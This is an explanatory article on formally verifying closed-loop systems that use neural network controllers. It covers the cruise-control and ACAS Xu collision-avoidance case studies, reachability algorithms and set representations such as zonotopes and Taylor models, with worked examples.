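# Closed-loop verification of neural network controllers in cyber-physical systems

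## A neural network inside a control loop

Closed-loop verification means proving mathematically that a physical system and the computer program controlling it behave as required together in every situation within a stated range, not just those tested. Engineers call such combinations of machinery and software cyber-physical systems; examples include cars, aircraft, drones and power grids. Verification became harder when engineers began to replace hand-written control programs with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to data.

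The usual way of showing that safety-critical software is fit for use does not work for neural networks. In aviation, engineers break down the requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for each component, then check each piece of code against its own. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a network usually has no such requirement to check. Its designers describe what they want through a set of examples, which give the right answer only for some inputs. The researchers proposed proving the safety of the whole system instead, including how the network and the physics affect each other.

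### The plant and the controller

Adaptive cruise control is a small example. A car with this system holds the speed its driver has set and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 12 benchmarks of a yearly friendly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on the same problems and hardware.

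The plant is the physical system under control, described by equations of motion. Here it consists of two cars, the lead car and the "ego" car behind it, which carries the controller. The state of the plant is the list of numbers that, together with all later commands, determines how it will move. Six numbers are enough: a position $p$, a speed $v$ and an acceleration $a$ for each car. Both cars obey the same three equations, in which a dot marks a rate of change and $a_c$ is the acceleration that the driver or the controller commands:

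$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2a_c - 0.0001\,v^2 .$$

In the third equation, the actual acceleration approaches the commanded acceleration with a lag of about half a second, and air drag reduces it slightly (by about 0.045 m/s² at 30 m/s).

The controller turns a measured state into a command. In the benchmark, it is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons each. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and it returns one number, the commanded acceleration. It does not receive either car's acceleration, so the lead car's braking affects its command only through the changing distance and relative speed. The measurement therefore differs from the state, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) uses $y$ for what the controller receives and $x$ for the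 state.

A feedforward network passes numbers from layer to layer in one direction. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the standard definition: each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and applies an activation function $\mu$ to every entry,

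$$y_i = \mu(W_i\,y_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad y_0 = \text{the input}.$$

A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\mu(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, depending on the input, and every pattern of on and off neurons gives a different linear formula. According to Kochdumper and colleagues, the exact set of outputs of a network with $v$ neurons can have up to $2^v$ separate pieces, which is more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred neurons.

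### Closing the loop

A closed loop is the plant, the sensors and the controller together, where each command changes the state that the controller sees next. Writing $x$ for the whole state, $u$ for the command, $N$ for the network (including whatever turns the state into its inputs) and $\Delta$ for the control period, the loop is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), \qquad u(t) = N(x(k\Delta)) \ \text{ for } k\Delta \le t < (k+1)\Delta .$$

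In sample-and-hold control, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between. *POLAR* (2021), a paper on one of the verification tools, describes a trajectory this way. From an initial state, the controller computes a command, the state evolves under that command for one period according to the differential equation, and the controller then reads the new state and repeats the process. The cruise controller has a period of 0.1 s, so it issues 50 commands in 5 s, and at 30 m/s the car travels 3 m during each period.

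The remaining symbol, $w$, is the disturbance, which is anything that affects the plant but is not chosen by the controller, such as wind or an imperfect motor. The engineer knows its bounds but not its value. The cruise control benchmark has no disturbance because it fixes the lead driver's command at −2 m/s². A harder version would let that command vary within a range. Another benchmark, a simple steered vehicle called Unicycle, has an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. The tool JuliaReach models that error as an unknown constant, so its proof covers a constant error of any allowed size but not one that changes over time.

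A proof about trajectories makes sense only if a starting state, a command signal and a disturbance signal together determine a single trajectory. A condition called Lipschitz continuity guarantees this by limiting how steeply $f$ can change as the state changes.

The definition of the loop also includes its timing. Clavière and colleagues give the controller a full period to compute, so a command based on one sample takes effect only at the next. A controller might instead update its command continuously. A higher sampling frequency usually improves control performance, but ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) observe in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that it makes verification harder for existing methods. Timing can also determine whether a network meets its requirement. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a network balancing a single pendulum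 meets its requirement under sample-and-hold with a period of 0.05 s. The fourth tool, immrax, handles only continuous feedback. The same network fails under continuous feedback, because a simulation from one corner of the starting set misses the required region.

A loop of this kind is a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete switches. The cars move smoothly while the command jumps ten times a second. The usual formal description is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, a differential equation for each mode, and rules for when the system may jump from one mode to another and what the jump changes. Sample-and-hold needs only one mode and a clock. The clock runs from 0 to $\Delta$, and then a jump replaces the command with $N(x)$ and resets the clock. Other systems switch between modes. VerticalCAS, a benchmark on collision avoidance between two aircraft,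 has nine networks, and the last advice given to the pilot determines which network computes the next. Certain networks can even be rewritten as hybrid automata, so that older tools for hybrid systems apply to the whole loop, but Kochdumper and colleagues note that every neuron then becomes an extra state variable.

### What the loop must do

A proof needs a formal specification, which states the required behaviour precisely enough that any trajectory either satisfies it or does not. Three kinds recur in the competition. A safety specification forbids a set of states. For example, a cart on a spring must keep all four of its state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 s. A reach specification requires the system to reach a goal set, so the Unicycle has to enter a small box around the origin within 10 s. A reach-avoid specification requires the system to reach a goal set without entering an unsafe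 set. In the navigation benchmark, a robot starts near the point (3, 3), has to stay out of a square obstacle between it and the origin, and must be in a square around the origin after 6 s.

Cruise control has a safety specification. Both cars are driving normally when the lead car starts to brake, and for the next 5 s the gap $D$ must be at least 10 m plus 1.4 s times the ego car's own speed. Researchers often write such requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, one of the languages that Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey. There the rule becomes

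$$\Box_{[0,5]}\,\bigl(D - 1.4\,v_{\text{ego}} \ge 10\bigr),$$

where the box means "at every moment from 0 to 5 s".

At 30 m/s the required gap is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 m. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 m along the road and the ego car between 10 and 11 m, so the initial gap is between 79 and 100 m. The lead car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the ego car at 30 to 30.2 m/s.

These starting conditions leave a wide safety margin. In the worst case, the gap is 79 m, the lead car is travelling at 32 m/s and the ego car at 30.2 m/s. If the ego car ignores the lead car and holds its speed, the equations give a gap of about 67 m after 5 s, well above the required 52.3 m, even though the lead car has slowed to about 23 m/s. The gap falls below the required distance only at about 6.6 s. A proof that the network meets this specification is therefore no evidence that the network can brake, and the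 benchmark is a fairly easy test of verification tools.

### Why proofs about the network alone fall short

An open-loop property is a statement about the network's outputs for given inputs, with no plant involved. For the cruise controller, one might try to prove that the network commands braking whenever the gap is below 52 m and the lead car is at least 5 m/s slower. Tools for checking such properties are well developed and have a yearly competition, VNN-COMP.

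The property is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The network could satisfy it and still brake too gently, or start braking at 52 m when it should have started at 70 m. It could also violate the property and be safe, because a car that slows down early never gets into the situation the property describes. The inputs that matter depend on where the plant goes, which in turn depends on the network's earlier outputs. A closed-loop proof has to track this dependence through all 50 control steps.

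### Verified, falsified, unknown

A closed-loop property must hold from infinitely many initial states, so no finite number of simulations can prove it. Verification tools instead use the reachable set, which consists of all states the closed loop can be in at a given time, from any allowed initial state and under any allowed disturbance. They can rarely compute this set exactly, so they compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and is usually larger.

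If the over-approximation never touches the unsafe set, neither does the true reachable set, and the verdict is "verified". If it does touch, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the system cannot reach. A verdict of "falsified" requires an actual trajectory that violates the specification, and the search for such a trajectory is called falsification. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that responds to an overlap by simulating the system from 1,000 random points in the cruise-control starting set. If any run violates the specification, the system is unsafe. If none does, the verdict is "unknown". Ordinary simulation has rounding and step-size errors, so CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, re-checks a violating run with set-based methods before it reports a falsification.

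A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it also never rejects a safe one. Safety depends on soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that printed "unknown" for every problem would be sound. Tran and colleagues' tool also has an exact mode, which is both sound and complete for ReLU networks with linear plants in discrete time. It returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a full set of counterexamples, but requires much more computation.

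An "unknown" result depends on the tool and its settings at least as much as on the system. CORA returned "unknown" on one of the competition's double-pendulum problems. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, verified the same problem in 67 s after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so in 14 minutes with 72 pieces. Splitting helps because the approximations are tighter on smaller sets. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that automatically splits any region that remains inconclusive and tries again.

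On cruise control all four tools returned "verified", the slowest of them in just over 3 s.

### What a closed-loop theorem assumes

That verdict is a theorem that, from every state in the starting set, the loop's two equations produce a trajectory that satisfies the distance rule throughout the first 5 s. Every closed-loop theorem has this form and depends on the same five things.

1. The specification. Somebody chose the distance rule and the 5 s, and other choices are possible. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) treats a cruise-control task in which only an actual collision counts as unsafe, and its guarantee has no time limit. That theorem permits following distances that the competition's rule forbids, and it continues to hold long after the competition's has run out.

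2. The set of starting states. In Tran and colleagues' earlier version of the benchmark the lead car brakes harder, at −5 m/s², and the initial gap is only 59 to 62 m. With a linear model of the cars, their controller was safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s. In each of the three speed bands they tested between 24 and 27 m/s, it was unsafe.

3. The plant model. When Tran and colleagues added air drag to that model, all six speed bands became unsafe, including the three that had been safe. They called this surprising, and it is, given how weak the drag is. The two models also differ in another way (one advances in steps of 0.1 s, the other is continuous), so drag may not be the whole explanation.

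4. The sensing model. The cruise controller in the competition receives the exact distance and the exact speeds, at exactly the right instants. A real car measures them by radar, with errors. The theorem does not cover a car whose radar reads two metres long, unless the loop's equations include that error.

5. A correct tool. A proof by computer depends on the program that produced it, down to the rounding of its arithmetic. JuliaReach, for one, uses interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through each operation so that the true value stays between them. The competition's organisers publish the code so that others can rerun it, and there is reason to: their report's table of immrax results marks a spacecraft-style attitude-control problem as falsified, while the accompanying text describes the same problem as verified.

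## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Much of the research on verifying neural network controllers developed around ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near, ACAS Xu advises the aircraft that carries it (the "ownship") whether and how to turn. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing as a successor to TCAS, the system on large airliners. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. Verification studies usually count these as collisions.

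### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X did not write its rules by hand. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the rules come from a Markov decision process, a model in which every action leads to possible next states with known probabilities and earns a reward. Near collisions carry a penalty, and so do unnecessary alerts and reversals of earlier advice. A computer gives each action $a$ in each state $s$ a score $Q(s,a)$ by repeating the update

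$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

until the scores settle. $R$ is the immediate reward, $T$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight. The system then advises the action with the best score.

The resulting table of scores for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB, which is a problem for the certified computers on aircraft. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 networks that need less than 3 MB can replace the table.

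The system has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5° per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3° per second. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of $\tau$. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five outputs, for a total of about 13,300 weights and biases, or roughly 600,000 across all 45 networks.

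Compressing the tables into neural networks loses some information. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source imitations: VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. Their VerticalCAS networks shrank a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB. Although training penalised errors much more heavily if they could change the best advisory, the networks chose the same advisory as the table only 94.9% of the time.

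There is no good evidence that any aircraft in service uses the networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) described the FAA as exploring the 45-network version. In 2020, Clavière and colleagues wrote that ACAS Xu takes its advisories from lookup tables and called the networks an alternative design. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, also treated the networks as a prototype. None of these researchers mentions a deployed version that uses networks, so their findings apply to a research prototype, not the table-based system.

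### What Reluplex proved

The program Reluplex decides whether some input within given limits makes a network's outputs satisfy given linear inequalities. To prove a property, the user has Reluplex search for an input that violates it. The property holds if no such input exists; otherwise, Reluplex returns one as a counterexample.

The main difficulty is again the number of on-off patterns, here up to $2^{300}$. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, the value before the ReLU and the value after it, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It then corrects the violations one at a time. The program splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only after that neuron has needed five corrections. Most neurons never need a split.

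Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. One was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether. It also proved five other properties on every network tested. It proved a seventh on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. On an eighth, it timed out without reaching any result.

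The remaining two properties failed. One required the network to advise either a weak left turn or "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was a weak left turn and the vertical separation was large. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither, contradicting the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. The other required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team decided this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

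The proofs may also be unsound because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. The program monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Even perfect proofs of all ten properties would not rule out a collision. A network that alternates every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn satisfies the property about an intruder ahead, because it never advises "clear of conflict", but the ownship flies almost straight on. Julian and Kochenderfer could not exclude this behaviour in HorizontalCAS when they allowed position errors of up to 5% of the distance, because in many situations the networks could advise either strong turn, whatever the previous advisory had been. The property also does not ensure that a turn starts early enough to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left the question of collisions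 to future work and suggested combining Reluplex with existing proofs about the table-based controller.

### Forward from the first encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer were among the first to include the motion of the aircraft. They divided the possible states into small cells and used ReluVal, another network verification tool, to find every advisory the networks could give somewhere in each cell. They assumed that any of those advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, and computed where the aircraft could be one second later. Every cell that overlapped this region counted as reachable. They repeated this step until either a collision cell became reachable or the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set stopped changing first, the proof holds for any length of time, since further steps would only produce the same cells.

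For VerticalCAS this required 653,600 cells and about 5.5 hours of processor time. The intruder flew level, and the pilot followed each advisory with an acceleration within $\delta$ of a nominal value. At $\delta$ = 5 ft/s², the method guaranteed 101 ft of vertical separation when the aircraft lost horizontal separation, just above the required 100 ft. At 6 ft/s², it could guarantee only 12 ft, so the result was inconclusive.

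Pilot delay caused a more serious problem. If the pilot responded up to three seconds late, collisions became reachable because the networks kept reversing their advice. The networks might advise a descending ownship to climb, but it would pass below the intruder before the pilot reacted, and the networks would then advise it to descend. A simple rule that prevented a second reversal restored the proof.

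HorizontalCAS was harder to verify, requiring 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time even with speeds fixed at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. The method guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft if the ownship followed the advised turn rates exactly and the intruder flew straight, but this guarantee did not hold when either aircraft deviated slightly. Retraining with a lower penalty for alerts made the system safe for deviations of 0.2° per second, but it also made alerts more frequent.

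Clavière and colleagues objected that this method checks the aircraft only once per second. This matters at high speeds. In their own study, the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s, so an aircraft approaching head-on crosses the 1,000 ft wide collision circle in 0.8 s and could do so between two checks. The objection is weaker for the HorizontalCAS result, where the speeds are 200 and 185 ft/s. Every moment is within half a second of a check, and the distance can shrink by at most 193 ft in that time, so a separation of 1,046 ft at every check leaves over 850 ft in between.

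Their own method covers every instant. They considered aircraft at the same altitude, which involves only five of the original networks, and started each encounter when the intruder came within 8,000 ft. They divided these states into 198,764 boxes and followed each one forwards for up to 20 s. For each one-second control period, they computed a region containing all positions during that period. They then bounded the network's outputs to find the possible advisories, and continued with a separate box for each advisory. If this failed to prove a starting box safe, they split it into eight and tried again, at most twice.

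After about 12 days, the analysis had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe and left the rest undecided. Encounters in which the intruder approached from the front left or front right were the hardest, with about 75% proved safe.

Some of the undecided states must be unsafe for any network, so no tool could have proved all the starting states safe. In an exactly head-on encounter, the controller's first command takes effect after one second. By the study's equations, even an uninterrupted strong turn from then on leaves the aircraft about 485 ft apart at the closest point, inside the 500 ft circle.

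### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran worked backward, checking whether any path that ends in a collision begins in a permitted starting state. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system.

The verification method adds a rounding step in front of the networks, so that positions, headings and speeds take only values on a grid. The rounded system behaves like a large lookup table, and verifying it requires running the networks only on grid points.

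1. Divide the collision set into small pieces. By symmetry the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 pieces, covering the aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings, the last command, and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout.
2. For one piece, run the equations of motion backwards for one second under that command. With a fixed turn rate the equations are linear, so the set of earlier states is exact.
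3. Find the grid points that cover this set and run the networks on them. Which network was active depends on the command before, so try all five possibilities. Keep only the points at which the network really gives the command assumed in step 2.
4. If any of these points lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder (10 nautical miles, the limit of the system's range), a path leads from a permitted start to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second from the states that remain.
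5. If every path runs out of earlier states before reaching a permitted start, the rounded system is safe.

When the search found a path, Bak and Tran replayed it from the same start with the original, unrounded networks. If the replay was safe, they refined the grid and searched again.

The search usually found a collision with the original networks in control in less than a minute. In one, the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. In another, an intruder approaches from behind while the ownship is already moving away from its path, and the system causes a collision by turning the ownship back. Evaluators often compare the total number of near collisions with and without a collision-avoidance system, which can hide the collisions that the system causes. In a third, the collision follows a sudden change from a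 weak left turn to a strong right turn when the intruder's bearing jumps from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Random simulation was much less effective than the backward search. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, the same number as in an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, mostly between a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When vertical separation was shrinking, about one batch in 14 would contain a collision. In 150 million same-altitude encounters, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than 452 ft/s, but the backward search found one at 882 ft/s.

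The method also proved safety for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covers only the system with the rounding step. It also checks for collisions only once a second, a serious limitation when the closing speed can reach 2,400 ft/s. The counterexamples have neither limitation, since each is an actual run of the original networks that ends in a collision. Of these closed-loop results, I would most trust the finding that the prototype is unsafe over its full intended range of speeds.

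### VerticalCAS by hand

The yearly verification competition includes a version of VerticalCAS small enough to check with a pocket calculator. Each of its nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. Let $h$ be the intruder's altitude minus the ownship's, $\dot h$ the ownship's climb rate and $a$ its vertical acceleration. Each second,

$$h_{k+1} = h_k - \dot h_k - \tfrac{1}{2}a, \qquad \dot h_{k+1} = \dot h_k + a .$$

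At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below ($h$ between −133 and −129) and the ownship is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s. The vertical distance must exceed 100 ft after each of the next ten seconds. An ordinary upward advisory ("do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more") lets the pilot accelerate at $g/4$, $7g/24$ or $g/3$, where $g$ is 32.2 ft/s². A strengthened climb advisory requires $g/3$. (Sasaki and colleagues give the climb rates in feet per second, evidently a misprint, because 1,500 ft/s is faster than sound.)

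Suppose the network gives an ordinary upward advisory from the first second, with the intruder 129 ft below and a climb rate of −22.5 ft/s. Whether the specification holds then depends only on the pilot's acceleration. At $g/4$, $h$ becomes −110.5, −100.1 and then −97.7 ft, which violates the specification. At $7g/24$, it becomes −111.2, −102.8 and then −103.8 ft, which satisfies it.

At −28.5 ft/s, no network could meet the specification. Even from −133 ft, the most favourable start, the strongest permitted climb gives −109.9 and then −97.5 ft. A failure here is therefore a fault in the set of starting states. At −25.5 ft/s, the strongest climb keeps most starts safe, but from −129 ft it gives −108.9 and then −99.5 ft. Since the specification covers all starts, no network could meet it there either.

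The 2026 competition results agree with these calculations. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed two kinds of pilot, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. JuliaReach analysed only the first kind and reached the same verdicts.

| Initial climb rate | Middle response | Worst response | Strongest permitted climb, by hand |
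|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified | safe from every start |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified | safe from every start |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified | fails from starts above about −129.5 ft |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified | fails from every start |

Only one of the five falsified results, the one at −22.5 ft/s with the worst response, gives any information about the networks, because a strengthened climb advisory would have kept the ownship clear in that case.

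The benchmark can also be falsified without a collision, because it starts 25 s before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and checks only their vertical distance during the first ten seconds. In the example with $g/4$, the ownship comes 2.3 ft too close 22 s before horizontal separation is lost, and if the pilot keeps accelerating, the vertical distance is back above 103 ft a second later. The result does not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for their own VerticalCAS networks, because that proof counts a violation only once the aircraft have lost horizontal separation.

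The verified results are also narrower than the specification, which requires safety for every choice the pilot might make. With three possible accelerations each second, there can be up to $3^{10}$, or 59,049, responses over ten seconds. The organisers let tools use a single fixed rule for choosing the acceleration if they cannot handle all the responses efficiently, and all three tools did so. Even the "worst" rule may not produce the worst outcome. It would if the advisories stayed the same, but a different response changes the state that the network receives a second later, which may change its next advisory.

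## Computing the set of states a system can reach

Julian and Kochenderfer followed cells of states through time, and Clavière and colleagues followed boxes. General-purpose verification tools do the same for other plants and networks, often with more elaborate shapes. They enclose the reachable set, which for a starting set $X_0$ and disturbances from a set $W$ is

$$R(t) = \{\,x(t) \;:\; x(0) \in X_0,\ w(s) \in W \text{ for } 0 \le s \le t\,\}.$$

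The tools differ mainly in how they describe an enclosing set and in how much they remember about the relations between variables.

### The forward algorithm

For a loop with sample-and-hold control, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Describe the current set. $X_k$ must contain every state the loop can be in at time $k\Delta$. At the beginning it is the given starting set.
2. Bound the network. Find a set $U_k$ that contains the command $N(x)$ for every $x$ in $X_k$.
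3. Move the plant forward by one control period, with the command constant. This produces $X_{k+1}$, which contains all possible states at the end of the period, and a larger set that contains all possible states during it.
4. Check the specification. The larger set must not touch the unsafe set. If the system has to reach a goal, one of the sets $X_k$ must lie entirely inside it.
5. Continue with $X_{k+1}$ until the time limit.

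Soundness follows by induction. If $X_k$ contains every possible state and steps 2 and 3 never lose one, then $X_{k+1}$ also contains every possible state.

Step 3 has to solve a differential equation for infinitely many states at once, with a guaranteed bound on the error. Many tools guess an enclosure and then check it. Suppose the cruise-control car has zero acceleration and its network commands something between −1 and 0 m/s². Without drag, the acceleration $a$ changes at the rate $-2a + 2a_c$. A tool might guess that $a$ stays between −0.25 and 0.05 m/s² for the next 0.1 s. Within those limits the rate lies between −2.1 and 0.5 m/s³, so $a$ can only reach values between −0.21 and 0.05. Because these values lie inside the guessed range, a standard theorem on differential equations guarantees that the true acceleration stays within this smaller range. (The exact range is −0.18 to 0.) The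 check is one round of Picard iteration, which *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) names as a way to apply polynomial enclosures to continuous-time plants.

### One step by hand

A loop with a single state variable is enough to show where precision gets lost. In each step the network commands $-0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the plant adds the command to the state, so the next state is

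$$x^{+} = x - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Negative states stay where they are and positive states halve. The exact set after one step is therefore $[-1, 0.5]$.

In interval arithmetic, ReLU$(x)$ has the range $[0, 1]$, so the command lies in $[-0.5, 0]$. Adding it to the starting interval $[-1, 1]$ gives $[-1.5, 1]$, which is wider even though no state has moved away from zero. After ten steps, interval arithmetic gives $[-6, 1]$, while the true set is about $[-1, 0.001]$.

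The range for the command was exact, so a better verifier for the network alone would not have helped. The error came from the addition, which combined $x = -1$ with a command of −0.5, even though the network gives that command only at $x = 1$.

Linear bounds avoid this by keeping $x$ in the formula. For an input between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, Li and colleagues enclose ReLU between two straight lines:

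$$\alpha x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(x - \ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Here the upper line is $0.5x + 0.5$. Substituting both lines into the equation for the next state gives

$$0.75x - 0.25 \;\le\; x^{+} \;\le\; (1 - 0.5\alpha)\,x .$$

On $[-1, 1]$, the left side is at least −1 and the right side is at most $1 - 0.5\alpha$. The resulting range is $[-1, 0.5]$ for $\alpha = 1$, which is exact, and $[-1, 1]$ for $\alpha = 0$. Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a tool can search for a good value without risking soundness. Even when the range is exact, the bounds can be loose for individual states. At $x = 0$ they allow any next state between −0.25 and 0, although the true value is 0.

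For a network with several layers, Li and colleagues work from the output back to the input. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer. To find a lower bound, they replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. They then insert the layer's weights, which turns the bound into a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier, and repeat this until only the network's inputs remain. Each neuron's lines depend on its $\ell$ and $u$, which the same procedure can compute by starting at that neuron instead of the output. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. The method accepts any formula built from operations that have linear bounds, so it can treat the plant and network as a single function, as in the example.

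Splitting the starting interval at zero also makes the linear bounds exact for any $\alpha$, because the neuron is always off in one half and always on in the other. The split helps interval arithmetic less, because the two halves give $[-1, 0]$ and $[-0.5, 1]$, whose union is still $[-1, 1]$.

### Shapes that a computer can store

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each state variable and no relation between variables. A zonotope stores a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators:

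$$\Bigl\{\, c + \sum_i \xi_i\, g_i \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\Bigr\}.$$

A zonotope records how state variables vary together when they depend on the same factor $\xi_i$. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix is exact and takes little computation, since only the centre and each generator need to be multiplied. A ReLU that is on for some states in the set and off for others is harder to handle. The usual solution is to enclose its graph between two parallel lines and add a generator for the gap between them.

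Zonotopes are always convex and symmetric about their centre. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the factors, so they can also represent non-convex sets. For example, the points $(\xi, \xi^2)$ form a piece of a parabola, and any convex set containing it must also contain the region between the curve and its chord.

A star set has the same form as a zonotope, but its factors can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities instead of only $-1 \le \xi_i \le 1$. One star set can therefore exactly represent the part of a set where a neuron is on, and another can exactly represent the part where it is off. A hybrid zonotope represents all such parts in a single object. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines it using some factors that can only be −1 or 1 and linear equations that relate them to the continuous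 factors. With $n$ of these binary factors, one hybrid zonotope can describe up to $2^n$ convex pieces.

A Taylor model encloses a function instead of a set. It consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$, the remainder, such that $f(x)$ lies in $p(x) + I$ for every $x$ in a given domain. Le and colleagues give the rules for calculating with them. To add two Taylor models, add the polynomials and the remainders. The product of $(p_1, I_1)$ and $(p_2, I_2)$ has the polynomial $p_1 p_2$ and the remainder

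$$\mathrm{Int}(p_1)\,I_2 + \mathrm{Int}(p_2)\,I_1 + I_1 I_2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{Int}(p)$ is an interval containing all values of $p$. In reachability analysis the polynomials usually take the starting state as their variable, so each later state remains a formula in the state where its trajectory began.

Worked out by hand for the one-step example, the shapes give different results.

| Representation | Next set | Main cost |
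|---|---|---|
| Box | [−1.5, 1] | Loses all relations between variables |
| Zonotope | [−1, 0.75] | One more generator for each undecided ReLU |
| Polynomial zonotope | [−1.06, 0.5] | More terms at every step, and no quick exact test for overlap with an unsafe set |
| Taylor model | [−1, 0.63] | 210 coefficients per state variable for degree 4 in six variables, 1,820 in twelve |
| Star sets | [−1, 0.5] | Up to two stars for each undecided ReLU, four for two, and so on; a linear program for each limit |
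| Hybrid zonotope | [−1, 0.5] | A search over the switches for each limit |

The two polynomial results depend on which polynomial replaces ReLU. The polynomial zonotope uses $0.5x + 0.5x^2$, which is at most 0.125 too low on $[-1, 1]$. The Taylor model uses $0.25(1+x)^2$, which is at most 0.25 too high on the same interval, though each method could use the other's polynomial.

### Tools that carry sets forward

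*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane et al., 2025) distinguishes propagation methods, which pass a set of states through the network and then the plant, from combinatorial methods, which pose the same step as an optimisation problem. Propagation methods are faster but less precise.

Verisig is an early tool for loops whose networks use the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, instead of ReLU. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, used the fact that the sigmoid solves a differential equation. The function $g(t) = \sigma(tx)$ starts at 0.5 and satisfies

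$$\dot g = x\,g\,(1 - g),$$

so after one unit of artificial time it equals $\sigma(x)$. Each layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system, in which all the layer's neurons follow this equation for one unit of time before a jump passes their values to the next layer. An existing tool for hybrid systems, Flow*, can then analyse plant and network together using Taylor models.

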